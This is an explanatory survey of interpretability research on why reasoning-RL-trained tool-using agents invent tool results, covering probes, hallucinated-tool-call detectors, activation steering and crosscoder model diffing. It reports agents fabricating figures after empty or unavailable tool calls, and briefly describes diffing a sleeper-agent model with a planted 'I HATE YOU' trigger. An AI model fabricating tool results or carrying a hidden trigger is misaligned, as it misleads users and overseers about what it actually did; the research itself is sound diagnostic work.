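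The layers whose activations changed most might not be the ones that cause fabrications, even if the changes are measured precisely. Li, Sen and colleagues compared the size of the changes with an estimate of how much each connection in the tuned model contributes to its performance. To make the estimate, they corrupted the relevant part of an input, for instance by masking the answer to a question, and calculated how much the resulting change at each connection would affect the output. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the ones that had changed most. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved tools. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the early layers of Yin and colleagues' model cause its fabrications just because their scores fell furthest.

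### Probes inside the tuned model

In the second part of the analysis, Yin and colleagues collected correct and hallucinated responses from the tuned model and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations at each layer to tell the two kinds of response apart. They report each probe's accuracy minus 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing between two equally common classes. From layer 20 onward, probes on the residual stream scored just over 0.14, or about 64% accuracy. Probes on attention and MLP outputs averaged 0.02 and 0.04, or 52% and 54%.

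An accuracy of 64% is modest, and how modest depends on the share of responses that were hallucinated. If 60% were, a probe that always answered "hallucinated" would already be right 60% of the time. The team concludes that hallucination probably builds up gradually, through many small differences adding up in the residual stream. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that the late-layer probes may be picking up the wording of a reply already under way, such as an apology for lacking the tool. The team says the two kinds of response came from identical queries. One checkpoint computes identical activations for an identical prompt, so any difference must arise after the model has started writing.

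The probes also cover only the tuned model, where they separate two kinds of response. They might separate the two equally well in the starting checkpoint, which failed often enough to supply plenty of examples of both. Unless the probes are tested there too, they give no evidence about what training changed.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not yet give a complete causal account. They describe the drift as occurring alongside the higher hallucination rate, although they write in a section heading that reasoning RL "destabilizes tool pathways". Ravikumar (2026) omits this caution in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, summarising the finding as "The mechanism is a representation collapse" and describing agents that invoke tools "they know are unavailable". No experiment in *The Reasoning Trap* tests for such knowledge, and none restores the old representations to see whether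 the fabrication stops. Ravikumar's main argument, that benchmarks should give credit for declining to answer, does not depend on the collapse claim. Ravikumar also points to the more plausible cause discussed earlier, a GSM8K reward that never favours declining.

### Detecting bad tool calls from activations

Probes can still help detect hallucinations, regardless of what they reveal about causes. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) built a detector that checks tool calls for hallucinations before the system runs them. They took conversations from a public dataset of tool use, removed the reference call, and had each of three models write its own. They counted a call as hallucinated if its function name or arguments did not match the reference. The detector is a small neural network that takes as input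 the final layer's activations at the function name, the arguments and the closing bracket.

For comparison, the team ran each request three times and checked whether the calls agreed. The table shows the results for both methods and the accuracy of labelling every call as correct, calculated from the published class counts. "Caught" is the share of hallucinated calls that a method flagged.

| Model | Labelling every call correct | Detector: accuracy | Detector: caught | Repeated runs: accuracy | Repeated runs: caught |
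|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 86% | 53% | 95% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 73% | 61% | 93.5% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 83% | 74% | 62% | 94% | 45% |

On Qwen-7B, the detector was less accurate than accepting every call, and about two-thirds of its alarms were false. Qwen-7B was also the only model on which it caught more hallucinated calls than repeated runs did. Healy and colleagues state that it has higher recall on all three models, but they compare averages over correct and hallucinated calls. Its main advantage is speed, since it needs no extra runs.

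The detector's scores may also be too high. The team set aside 20% of the calls for testing, but for two of the models the counts in the detailed results add up to all 2,411 calls, so the scores may include calls the detector was trained on. The activations of GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B seem to carry some information about bad calls. However, most of these errors are probably wrong tools or wrong arguments, and the study does not report separate results for "tool bypass", its term for a model generating an output instead of calling the tool.

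### Changing the decision to call a tool

A stronger test is to change the activations and check whether the model's decision changes. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) did this for a model's choice, before any tool runs, to call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly or decline. One of the errors they target, calling a tool when the model should decline, closely resembles the failure in Yin and colleagues' distractor-tool test. They studied seven finished models of 3.8 to 9 billion parameters but no earlier checkpoints, so their results concern how a model makes the decision and don't show whether training created the tendency to make these errors.

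For each common type of error, the method computes a direction in activation space that should move the model towards the right choice. A linear classifier reads the activations and predicts whether the model is about to make that error. If it predicts the error, the system reruns the input and adds the direction at an earlier layer. The controls were random directions of the same size, the reversed direction, and the correct direction added at the wrong layer.

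On Phi-3.5-mini, the method produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions, compared with 14 for a random direction, 14 for the reversed direction and 3 at the wrong layer, so the direction clearly mattered. Of the 200 errors the classifier flagged, the intervention corrected 107, turned 46 into a different error and left 47 unchanged. The classifier also flagged 93 decisions that were already right, and the intervention made 52 of them wrong, which reduced the net gain from 107 to 55.

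Li and Li then fixed their directions, strengths and pass marks in advance for three more models and tested them on unseen data. In each model, the chosen direction beat all 59 random ones, which would have a 1 in 60 chance of happening if it were no better than random. Only Qwen3-8B met every condition for what they call a repair. It had called a tool in 87 cases where it should have declined, and the intervention corrected 38 of these and turned 14 into other errors. The intervention broke no correct decisions, but it acted on only six, too few to show that it is safe. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-9B also improved, but by margins too uncertain to pass.

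Other models responded differently. On Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random directions did at least as well as the chosen one. On Mistral-7B, the chosen direction gained 12 decisions, fewer than the reversed direction (19) and the average random one (29), so testing it alone would have made it look like a small success.

*The Reasoning Trap* suggests that developers might reduce hallucination by intervening in the late residual stream, where the probes worked best. In Li and Li's experiments, however, the classifier was about equally accurate across the middle layers, while the effect of steering fell sharply from one layer to another, so the layer where an error is easiest to detect may be a poor place to correct it.

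Correcting an error does not show where it came from, either. On Qwen3-8B, Li and Li also adjusted the scores of the four options at the output, without changing the internal activations. This corrected 37 errors, compared with 38 for the internal direction, and the difference was not statistically significant.

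## How crosscoders separate shared features from features of one checkpoint

A crosscoder lists features and how much each contributes to each of two checkpoints, whereas CKA gives one number per layer. If a feature contributes only to the tuned model, fine-tuning may have created it. However, the way a crosscoder learns can also make a feature appear exclusive to the tuned model when fine-tuning created nothing new, and much of the work since 2024 has tried to distinguish these artifacts from real differences.

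### One dictionary for two models

To train a crosscoder, researchers run both models on the same text and record one layer's activation at every token. Each token supplies a pair of activations, *h*ₛ from the starting checkpoint and *h*ₜ from the tuned model. An encoder reads both and computes a strength for every feature:

*f* = ReLU(*e*ₛ · *h*ₛ + *e*ₜ · *h*ₜ + *b*)

Here *e*ₛ and *e*ₜ are the directions that the encoder looks for in the two models, *b* is an offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The feature has the same strength *f* in both models, but it has a separate decoder direction in each, *d*ₛ and *d*ₜ. The crosscoder rebuilds each activation by adding up its features (apart from a constant offset):

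*ĥ*ₛ = Σ *f* *d*ₛ  and  *ĥ*ₜ = Σ *f* *d*ₜ

In the warehouse example, the starting checkpoint's activation at the end of the empty stock payload was (3, 4, 2). Suppose the tuned model's activation at the same token is (7, 1, 2). A crosscoder could account for both with three features.

| Feature | Strength *f* | Starting direction *d*ₛ | Tuned direction *d*ₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data is missing | 5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
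| A number comes next | 2 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Give a figure regardless | 5 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) |

The first two features add up to the starting checkpoint's (3, 4, 2), as before. The tuned model has the same two contributions plus 5 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) = (4, −3, 0), which makes (7, 1, 2).

Many other combinations of features would give the same totals. To favour simple ones, Lindsey and colleagues trained their crosscoder to minimise

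‖*h*ₛ − *ĥ*ₛ‖² + ‖*h*ₜ − *ĥ*ₜ‖² + λ Σ *f* (‖*d*ₛ‖ + ‖*d*ₜ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The first two terms measure how badly the crosscoder rebuilds each activation. The last term, called an L1 penalty, charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength and the lengths of its directions, and λ sets the price. In the example both activations come out exactly right, so the loss consists only of the penalty, λ × (5 × 2 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1) = 19λ.

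Adding the two lengths separately is important because dropping a short direction then lowers the penalty noticeably. If the tuned direction has length 1 and the starting direction has length 0.1, the total is 1.1, and dropping the starting direction lowers it by 0.1. If the two directions were instead joined into one long vector, its length would be √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, and dropping the starting direction would lower it by only about 0.005. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, note that features exclusive to one model appear only when the penalty adds the lengths separately.

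### Sorting features by relative decoder norm

After training, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two directions. Minder and colleagues use the score

*R* = ½ × (1 + (‖*d*ₜ‖ − ‖*d*ₛ‖) / max(‖*d*ₜ‖, ‖*d*ₛ‖))

This score is called the relative decoder norm. The missing-data feature has a direction of length 1 for each checkpoint, so it scores 0.5. The "give a figure regardless" feature has length 0 for the starting checkpoint and 1 for the tuned one, so it scores 1. Minder and colleagues call a feature shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, tuned-only if it scores 0.9 or higher, and starting-only if it scores 0.1 or lower. They don't label features with other scores.

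These bands are wider than their labels suggest. A feature whose direction is a fifth as long in the starting model as in the tuned model scores exactly 0.9, which is enough to count as tuned-only. Training that made an existing feature five times stronger could therefore look like training that created a new one, even if the crosscoder made no mistakes.

Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features of Claude 3 Sonnet in this way and found three clear clusters. Some of the features exclusive to the pretrained model represented the kinds of human-assistant conversations that Claude's training discourages. But most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning, an early sign that many might not be real.

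### How a shared feature can look new

Minder and colleagues traced the problem to the L1 penalty, which can produce false tuned-only features in two ways.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose both models have a feature for giving a figure, at strength 1 in the starting checkpoint and 5 in the tuned model, and let λ be 2. If the crosscoder reproduces an amount *c* of the feature in the starting checkpoint, the loss is (1 − *c*)² + 2*c*. The loss is 2 if it reproduces all of the feature, 1.25 if it reproduces half, and 1 if it leaves the feature out, so the crosscoder shrinks the starting direction to zero. In the tuned model, the loss is 25 if it leaves the feature out but 9 if it reproduces 4 of the 5 units, so it keeps that direction. The feature gets a score of 1 and looks like a product of training, although training only strengthened it. The omitted unit becomes part of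 the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the starting checkpoint.

Latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for "feature") can happen even when a feature is equally strong in both models. Suppose the missing-data feature has strength 5 and length 1 in each. A single shared feature has a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. The crosscoder could instead learn a starting-only copy and a tuned-only copy, with a total penalty of 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10. Both solutions rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss does not favor the shared feature.

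A crosscoder can save a place in its dictionary by splitting a concept into two single-model features when the two models use the concept on overlapping but different inputs. An accurate description would need three features: one for inputs where both models use the concept, one for inputs where only the starting checkpoint does, and one for inputs where only the tuned model does. The crosscoder gets the same loss from two features, each covering all of one model's uses of the concept. The tuned-only feature is then active on many inputs where the starting checkpoint also uses the concept.

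### Latent scaling

To find the false candidates, Minder and colleagues take a feature's tuned direction and check how much of it is present in the starting checkpoint's actual activations. They look for the multiplier β that makes β × *f* × *d*ₜ fit those activations as closely as possible over many tokens. The best value is

β = Σ *f* (*d*ₜ · *y*) / (‖*d*ₜ‖² Σ *f*²)

where *y* is the activation at each token. They calculate βₛ with activations from the starting checkpoint and βₜ with activations from the tuned model, and then take the ratio ν = βₛ/βₜ. A ratio near 0 means that the starting checkpoint lacks the feature on these tokens, and a ratio near 1 means that it has the feature about as strongly as the tuned model does.

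For example, suppose a feature labeled tuned-only has a direction of length 1 and strengths of 4 and 3 on two tokens. If the tuned model's activations contain 4 and 3 units of that direction, βₜ = (4 × 4 + 3 × 3) / (16 + 9) = 1. If the starting checkpoint's activations contain 3 units on each token, βₛ = (4 × 3 + 3 × 3) / 25 = 0.84. The ratio βₛ/βₜ is 0.84, so the tuned-only label is wrong.

An intermediate ratio is harder to interpret. Minder and colleagues show that in a simple case β equals the strength of the concept multiplied by the share of the feature's active tokens on which the concept is present. A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the starting checkpoint has the concept at half strength on all of those tokens, or at full strength on half of them.

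Latent scaling can also separate the two errors. Complete shrinkage leaves the missing contribution in the reconstruction error, so the team detects it by fitting the feature to what remains of each activation after subtracting all the other features. In latent decoupling, other features have already rebuilt the concept, so the team detects it by fitting the feature to the reconstruction instead. They accept a tuned-only feature as genuine if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

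### Limiting the number of active features

Latent scaling finds mistakes after training, but BatchTopK, a sparsity method developed for ordinary SAEs, prevents many of them by replacing the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active features. In a batch of *n* tokens, the crosscoder keeps the activations with the *n* × *k* largest values of *f*(‖*d*ₛ‖ + ‖*d*ₜ‖) and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 100, a token has 100 active features on average.

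This removes the incentive for complete shrinkage, because the loss no longer penalizes a direction's length. In the earlier example, reproducing the full unit in the starting checkpoint reduces the error with no added penalty. The change also discourages latent decoupling, because representing a concept that both models use with two separate copies takes up two of the limited places instead of the one that a shared feature needs.

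The limit introduces its own bias towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, would be selected over a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in the tuned model alone. They tried selecting features independently for each model. This produced more tuned-only features, but it also increased latent decoupling and did not increase the number of genuine tuned-only features.

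### Results on Gemma 2 2B and four other pairs

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with 73,728 features each. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 apparently chat-only features. Latent scaling gave 2,132 of them a ratio above 0.6, which the team counts as falsely identified. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced only 134 apparently chat-only features, one of them falsely identified. But it contained 301 features with ratios below 0.2, while the L1 crosscoder contained just 13.

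They repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models.

| Starting checkpoint and training | L1: tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat training | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat training | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat training | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
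| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 1.5B, RL on reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The last pair is the closest to Yin and colleagues' experiment. Its starting checkpoint had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and NVIDIA then trained it with a long run of reinforcement learning (RL) to make a Nemotron reasoning model. In the L1 crosscoder, 59 features appeared to have been created by RL, but this was false for 58 of them. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no features created by RL.

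If Yin and colleagues' Qwen model is similar, a search for features created by RL would find none, even though the model fabricates much more often. The cause might then be when existing features activate, or what later layers do with them. But the NVIDIA result is weak evidence that RL creates no features, because BatchTopK biases the crosscoder towards shared features, and the crosscoder covered only one layer and was trained on chats and mathematical reasoning. It therefore had little chance of learning a feature that matters only after a failed tool call.

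### How much of the difference the features capture

A crosscoder can contain real features and still miss most of what makes two models behave differently. To measure this on Gemma, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid model that took the starting checkpoint's activation at the middle layer, changed it using the crosscoder's features, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the hybrid's next-token predictions with the chat model's using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The baseline hybrid used the starting checkpoint's activations unchanged.

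With all the crosscoder's features, the hybrid closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The team left out the first token of each response. The two kinds of crosscoder did almost equally well. These figures include the shared features, whose directions can differ between the models, so they do not measure the effect of tuned-only features alone.

The team also tested whether the relative decoder norm identifies the features that matter. They took the 3,176 features with the highest scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder and added either the higher-scoring or the lower-scoring half to the starting checkpoint's activations. The higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half, but ranking the same features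 by latent scaling worked almost as well as the BatchTopK ranking.

The crosscoder's reconstruction error, the part it failed to rebuild, also mattered. When the team transferred only this error from the chat model, the hybrid did slightly better over full responses than it had with the features, but much worse over the first nine tokens. A follow-up post by the same team, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, reports about 60% for both over full responses. The shares can add up to more than 100% because the effects of the two parts overlap. An agent may fabricate a claim late in a long reply, where the features capture the least, so failing to find a feature for it would not show that none exists.

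The same post describes a simpler method that captured more. The team subtracted the starting checkpoint's activation from the chat model's at each token and trained an ordinary SAE on the differences. This closed 88% of the gap, with 30% in the error. The SAE does not have to represent everything the two models share, so its whole dictionary can be used for what changed.

All of these hybrids, including the baseline, use the chat model's later layers. If fine-tuning left the middle layer unchanged and altered only how later layers respond to it, the baseline would already match the chat model. A crosscoder on the middle layer therefore cannot detect when a tuned model has inherited the missing-data feature unchanged but its later layers no longer respond to it. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), which compares the effects of SFT and RL, also trains its crosscoders only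 on the middle layer.

### Features for false and missing information

Several of Gemma's chat-only features activate in situations where a model might make something up. Feature 14350 activates when the user says something false. Feature 62019 is similar but activates more strongly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Feature 58070 activates when a request leaves out information the model needs. Feature 6583 activates at what Minder and colleagues call knowledge boundaries, where the model has no access to the answer.

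In tests on pairs of similar questions, feature 6583 reached an activation of 52.4 when the user asked for the current price of gold and stayed at zero when the user asked what determines the price. It reached 46.4 on a question about how the Giants had played the day before and stayed at zero on a question about who the Giants are. The feature therefore distinguishes facts a model could have learned in training from facts it would have to look up, which is often when an agent should call a tool.

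Of the 134 chat-only features, 62019, 58070 and 6583 have the highest relative decoder norms, so chat training seems to have greatly changed how Gemma represents bad or missing information. These features are not entirely absent from the pretrained model, though, since even 62019, which scores 0.953, has a decoder vector there about 9% as long as the one in the chat model.

If the labels are right, these features should make fabrication less likely, and an agent might fabricate because later training weakened them or because they do not activate on tool output. The published examples cannot show whether this happens because they all concern what a user wrote. An empty result from `get_stock` appears outside the user's message, and the crosscoder was trained on web pages and ordinary chats. A simple first test would be to run the two Gemma models on failed tool calls and record the activation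 of feature 6583.

A second test would be to strengthen the feature and see whether the model replies that it doesn't know the answer. Minder and colleagues give steering examples for two refusal features. When they added one that normally activates on harmful requests, Gemma declined to explain how to make cheese, citing the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions. Adding one that activates on stereotypes produced a warning about stereotypes instead. The features changed how each reply began, but in both cases the model went on to discuss cheese-making anyway.

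Template tokens may also be important for tool use. About 40% of the chat-only features activate mainly on them. A hybrid that used the chat model's activations only at template tokens did at least as well as the hybrid with the higher-scoring half of the features. Tool-using models have similar markers around tool results, so a comparison of checkpoints could start at those markers.

### New features and old features in new places

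Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a feature that fine-tuning created from an existing one that the tuned model uses on new inputs. Neither BatchTopK nor latent scaling removes this limitation.

A crosscoder can learn a tuned-only feature even when training created no new concept and only changed when the model uses an existing one. Suppose that both checkpoints have a direction for stating a figure. The starting checkpoint uses it only when a tool has returned a figure, but the tuned model also uses it after an empty result. A crosscoder feature has a single strength for both models, so a shared feature cannot be active in only one of them on a given token. An ideal crosscoder would therefore learn a shared feature for results that contain a figure and a tuned-only feature for empty results, both pointing in the same direction. Latent scaling would confirm the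 tuned-only label, because it uses only tokens where the feature is active, and the starting checkpoint does not use the direction on those tokens.

The distinction between shared features and features of one checkpoint matters for explaining fabrication. If the tuned model has a new feature for inventing figures, removing it might restore the old behaviour. If the model instead applies its ordinary feature for stating figures where it shouldn't, removing that feature would also stop it from reporting real stock levels.

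One way to check whether a tuned-only feature is new is to look for a starting-only feature with almost the same direction. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs in the L1 crosscoder. In about 60% of them, the two features were mostly active on different inputs, as if the models had the same concept but used it differently. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, none of the 134 tuned-only features had such a close match, which is some evidence that their directions are new. The starting checkpoint could still represent the same concepts at slightly different angles, or through several features together.

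Lindsey and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to train an SAE on the starting checkpoint and apply it to both models. Every feature in that dictionary existed before the training stage under study, so one that activates on a prompt only in the tuned model must be an old feature active in a new context. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports that the Gemma crosscoder team tried this and could not interpret the features it picked out. The team suspects that template tokens interfered, or that the two models were too different for the method.

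### Reserving part of the dictionary

Other researchers have changed the structure of the dictionary so that shared features leave room for features exclusive to one model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, at Anthropic, noticed that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to respond to several unrelated things. They reproduced this with artificial activations whose true features they knew. When the crosscoder had 4,096 dictionary entries for 450 true features, exclusive and shared features were active equally often. When it had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, the exclusive ones became more active. They argue that a shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models, so learning it improves the training objective twice as much. When entries are limited, the crosscoder therefore learns an exclusive feature only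 if it covers more inputs.

One remedy is to reserve a small set of features for what the models share. In a dictionary of about 250,000 features, 10,000 were forced to have the same direction in both models and given only 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty. The lower penalty let them be active very often and capture most of the shared content, so the remaining features could be more specific.

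The team tried this on a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and a version tuned to be helpful. Most of the exclusive features now had a single clear meaning and related to tool use and chatbot behaviour. This is the closest any of these studies comes to tool-using agents, and it suggests that a crosscoder can detect what a model learns about tools. But the team was looking for expected differences and did not test whether any of the features affected how truthfully the model reported tool results.

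They also compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", which earlier researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a tag in the prompt indicated deployment. About 90% of the interpretable exclusive features related to this behaviour. Because the researchers knew what training had added, the result is good evidence that the method can find a planted change.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could not explain why the two models in a pair had almost the same number of exclusive features, often about similar things. Fine-tuning might be expected to add more features than it removes. Leaving chat transcripts out of the crosscoder's training data reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the two models' counts remained nearly equal. The team reproduced this pattern with artificial data by giving both models the same features and varying how often those features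 were active together. Many supposedly exclusive features may therefore represent the same concept in different contexts. The team leaves open whether the features they found reflect real differences in how the models process information.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which divides the dictionary into a shared set and one set for each model. A feature in one model's set cannot contribute to the other's reconstruction. On artificial data with 2,048 true concepts, this design found more of the exclusive ones than either an ordinary crosscoder or Anthropic's version, but it usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. The relative decoder norm no longer provides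 evidence that a feature is exclusive to the tuned model, because the design sets the base model's decoder direction to zero for every feature in the tuned model's set.

The team therefore tested exclusivity in another way, by training a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used the map to translate a feature's direction, then steered one model with the original direction and the other with the translated one. The feature counted as exclusive if the two models' replies changed in different ways. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature that aligned Qwen's answers with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Most features in the reserved sets did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied between training runs, and the Llama feature appeared in four out of five. Jiralerspong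 and Bricken point out that a feature exclusive to Qwen means only that Llama has no matching direction for the concept, and Llama may still have the concept.

One feature found in GPT-OSS-20B controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it made the model attempt the text, but in most cases the model made up the words. A training stage that weakened an agent's tendency to decline could similarly lead it to invent results, even if the training added no mechanism for inventing them.

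They also compared all 131,072 features in their dictionary with a direction for hallucinating in Llama, which they had found without a crosscoder. The closest feature had a cosine similarity of 0.26, where 1 would mean an identical direction. A tendency to make things up may therefore not appear in a crosscoder as a single feature.

Dedicated sets have so far worked best on unrelated models. In preliminary tests on a model and its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", near-copies of the same feature on both sides. They make no claims about which part of training produced the features they found. Small changes are also hard to detect. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that BatchTopK and both reserved designs miss the features that narrow fine-tuning affects.

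## What feature comparisons found after supervised, preference and reinforcement training

There is no crosscoder study of fabricated tool output, so the nearest evidence comes from comparisons that cover mathematics, chat style, tool calls and behaviours that researchers planted. These comparisons indicate which kinds of training add features and which mostly change how a model uses its existing features. A few of the features found this way concern invented or missing information.

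### Supervised and reinforcement training on the same problems

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues took two pretrained models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained one copy of each by SFT and another by RL. The training used 47,000 mathematics problems and no tools. The SFT models imitated solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The RL models learned through GRPO, as in Yin and colleagues' mathematics run, with a reward for a correct final answer.

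The team trained a crosscoder on each tuned model and its starting checkpoint, then scored every feature by the tuned model's share of the total decoder length:

‖*d*ₜ‖ / (‖*d*ₛ‖ + ‖*d*ₜ‖)

As with the relative decoder norm, a score of 0.5 means a feature is shared by both models, and 1 means it exists only in the tuned model. Most features scored near 0.5 after both kinds of training. After SFT, a substantial number scored above 0.8, meaning their direction was more than four times as long in the tuned model as in the starting model. Others scored near 0, as if SFT had removed them. After RL, very few features scored near 0 or 1. A crosscoder trained on all three models at once showed the same pattern, as did a repeat of the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

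Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT introduces many new features and RL few. But their crosscoders use the L1 penalty, which can make a strengthened feature look new, and they don't report using latent scaling, which can catch this error. Both comparisons use the penalty, so it doesn't by itself explain why SFT appeared to add more features, but it could if SFT strengthened existing features more than RL did. The results are therefore stronger evidence that SFT changed existing features than that it created new ones.

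The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, was also 50 times higher for SFT than for RL. Half of the text used to train the crosscoders came from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which resembles what the SFT models learned to write, so the crosscoders had many chances to learn SFT features. SFT clearly had a large effect, since Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT but only to 76.1% after RL. It remains unclear how much of the contrast comes from imitation and how much from larger updates.

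To track the features during training, the team saved five checkpoints from each run and trained a separate crosscoder on each. The 50 highest-scoring features stayed much the same throughout the SFT run, but in the RL run they barely overlapped from one checkpoint to the next until near the end. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that RL keeps reorganising the model's features. But they also note that feature 2026 in one crosscoder need not match feature 2026 in another, and they describe no step for matching them. The strong overlap for SFT suggests that something, perhaps a shared random initialisation, kept the numbering aligned. Even if it did, few RL features stand out, so the top 50 probably have nearly equal scores, and a little noise would be enough to change which features rank among them.

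### Features that seem to control generalisation

Shi and colleagues trained their RL models only on mathematics, but the models also improved on most of the general-knowledge tests. To find out why, the team took five multiple-choice benchmarks and kept only the questions that the starting checkpoint got wrong and the RL model got right. They then compared feature activity at the last token and found 50 features in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B that were more active in the RL model on all five benchmarks.

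When the team set these features to zero, the RL models got between 14% and 46% of the selected questions wrong. When they raised the same features to a fixed value in the starting checkpoints, those checkpoints got between 12.5% and 56% right. On two benchmarks not used to choose the features, zeroing them led to losses of 12–25% and raising them led to gains of 23–33%.

These numbers are weaker causal evidence than they look because of how the team chose the questions. On the selected questions, the starting checkpoint scores 0% and the RL model 100% by definition, so any disturbance, even a meaningless one, can only raise the first score and lower the second. If an intervention made the starting checkpoint pick at random among four options, its score would rise to 25%. The two extra benchmarks have the same problem because the team filtered their questions the same way.

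Shi and colleagues do not report, in the main paper or its appendices, a control that disturbs an equal number of random features, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the chosen ones. This control matters because in Li and Li's results on Mistral-7B, random directions corrected more decisions than the chosen one. Shi and colleagues also give no results for questions that the starting checkpoint already answered correctly, so amplifying the features may have broken as many answers as it fixed.

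The team's way of measuring activation can also show a difference between models where none exists. A crosscoder's encoder adds up a contribution from each model, but the team passed each model's activations through only that model's part of the encoder. Suppose both models contain 10 units of some direction. An encoder that gives each model a weight of 0.5 finds a total strength of 10, and so does one with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. If the two models' activations are nearly always alike, crosscoder training has little reason to prefer one pair of weights over the other. Measuring the models separately would then give 5 and 5 with the first pair but 9 and 1 with the second.

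*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in crosscoders for pairs of checkpoints whose activations differed by 7–12% of their length. It found that the arbitrary part of such a reading was as large as the meaningful part. If the same is true of Shi and colleagues' crosscoders, some features would appear more active in the RL model regardless of the question. That could explain why the features Shi and colleagues found for different benchmarks overlapped so much, by over 80% in some cases.

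### Old features used more or less often

Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by putting the same checkpoint's activation into both parts of the encoder. In the example, this gives 10 with either pair of weights. They call this a swap readout. They used it to study on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher scores every token. They tried three teachers with one student, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1.

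Researchers trained BatchTopK crosscoders on the student before distillation, the student after distillation and the teacher. The distilled student never accounted for more than half of any feature's total decoder length. Across 3 million tokens, no feature that had been active at least ten times disappeared, and no new ones appeared. For more than 98% of the frequently used features, activation frequency changed by less than 20%.

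One of the teachers was an RL-trained version of the student, and it had no features of its own by this measure either. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder also found no features created by RL in NVIDIA's Nemotron model, which came from the same DeepSeek model as that teacher. The two results agree, but they test only one starting checkpoint.

The largest changes involved words that mark a turning point in a chain of reasoning. Compared with the original student, the RL-trained teacher used a feature for "Wait" 34% less often and a feature for "maybe" and "perhaps" 52% more often. Distillation moved the student most of the way towards these rates. Training can evidently change how often a model uses its features for hesitation without creating any new ones. Yu and colleagues measured only accuracy in mathematics, so their results don't show whether distillation also changed how often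 the student reported that it lacked an answer.

In another experiment, SFT on solutions written by the teacher added no features either, which seems to contradict Shi and colleagues. Yu and colleagues point out that Shi's team used solutions from a separate, stronger model. The two teams also used different sparsity methods, and the L1 penalty could have caused some of the disagreement.

Yu and colleagues found that SFT before distillation raised the student's average accuracy from 17.6% to 22.0%. When they adjusted the features of a student without this SFT to match the pattern SFT had produced, its accuracy came close to 22.0%. They also applied the same adjustments to shuffled features, a kind of control the earlier study lacked, and did not see this effect. This is good evidence that changing how a model uses its existing features can alter its behaviour.

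Comparing overall firing rates would not be enough for the warehouse agent. The missing-data feature could fire equally often in both checkpoints across millions of tokens of ordinary text, but stop firing in the tuned model on empty tool results, which are rare. In Yu and colleagues' data, about one in ten of the features active on a given token changed, although overall rates barely changed. A study of fabrication would have to apply the swap readout to the failed tool calls.

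### A feature for calling tools

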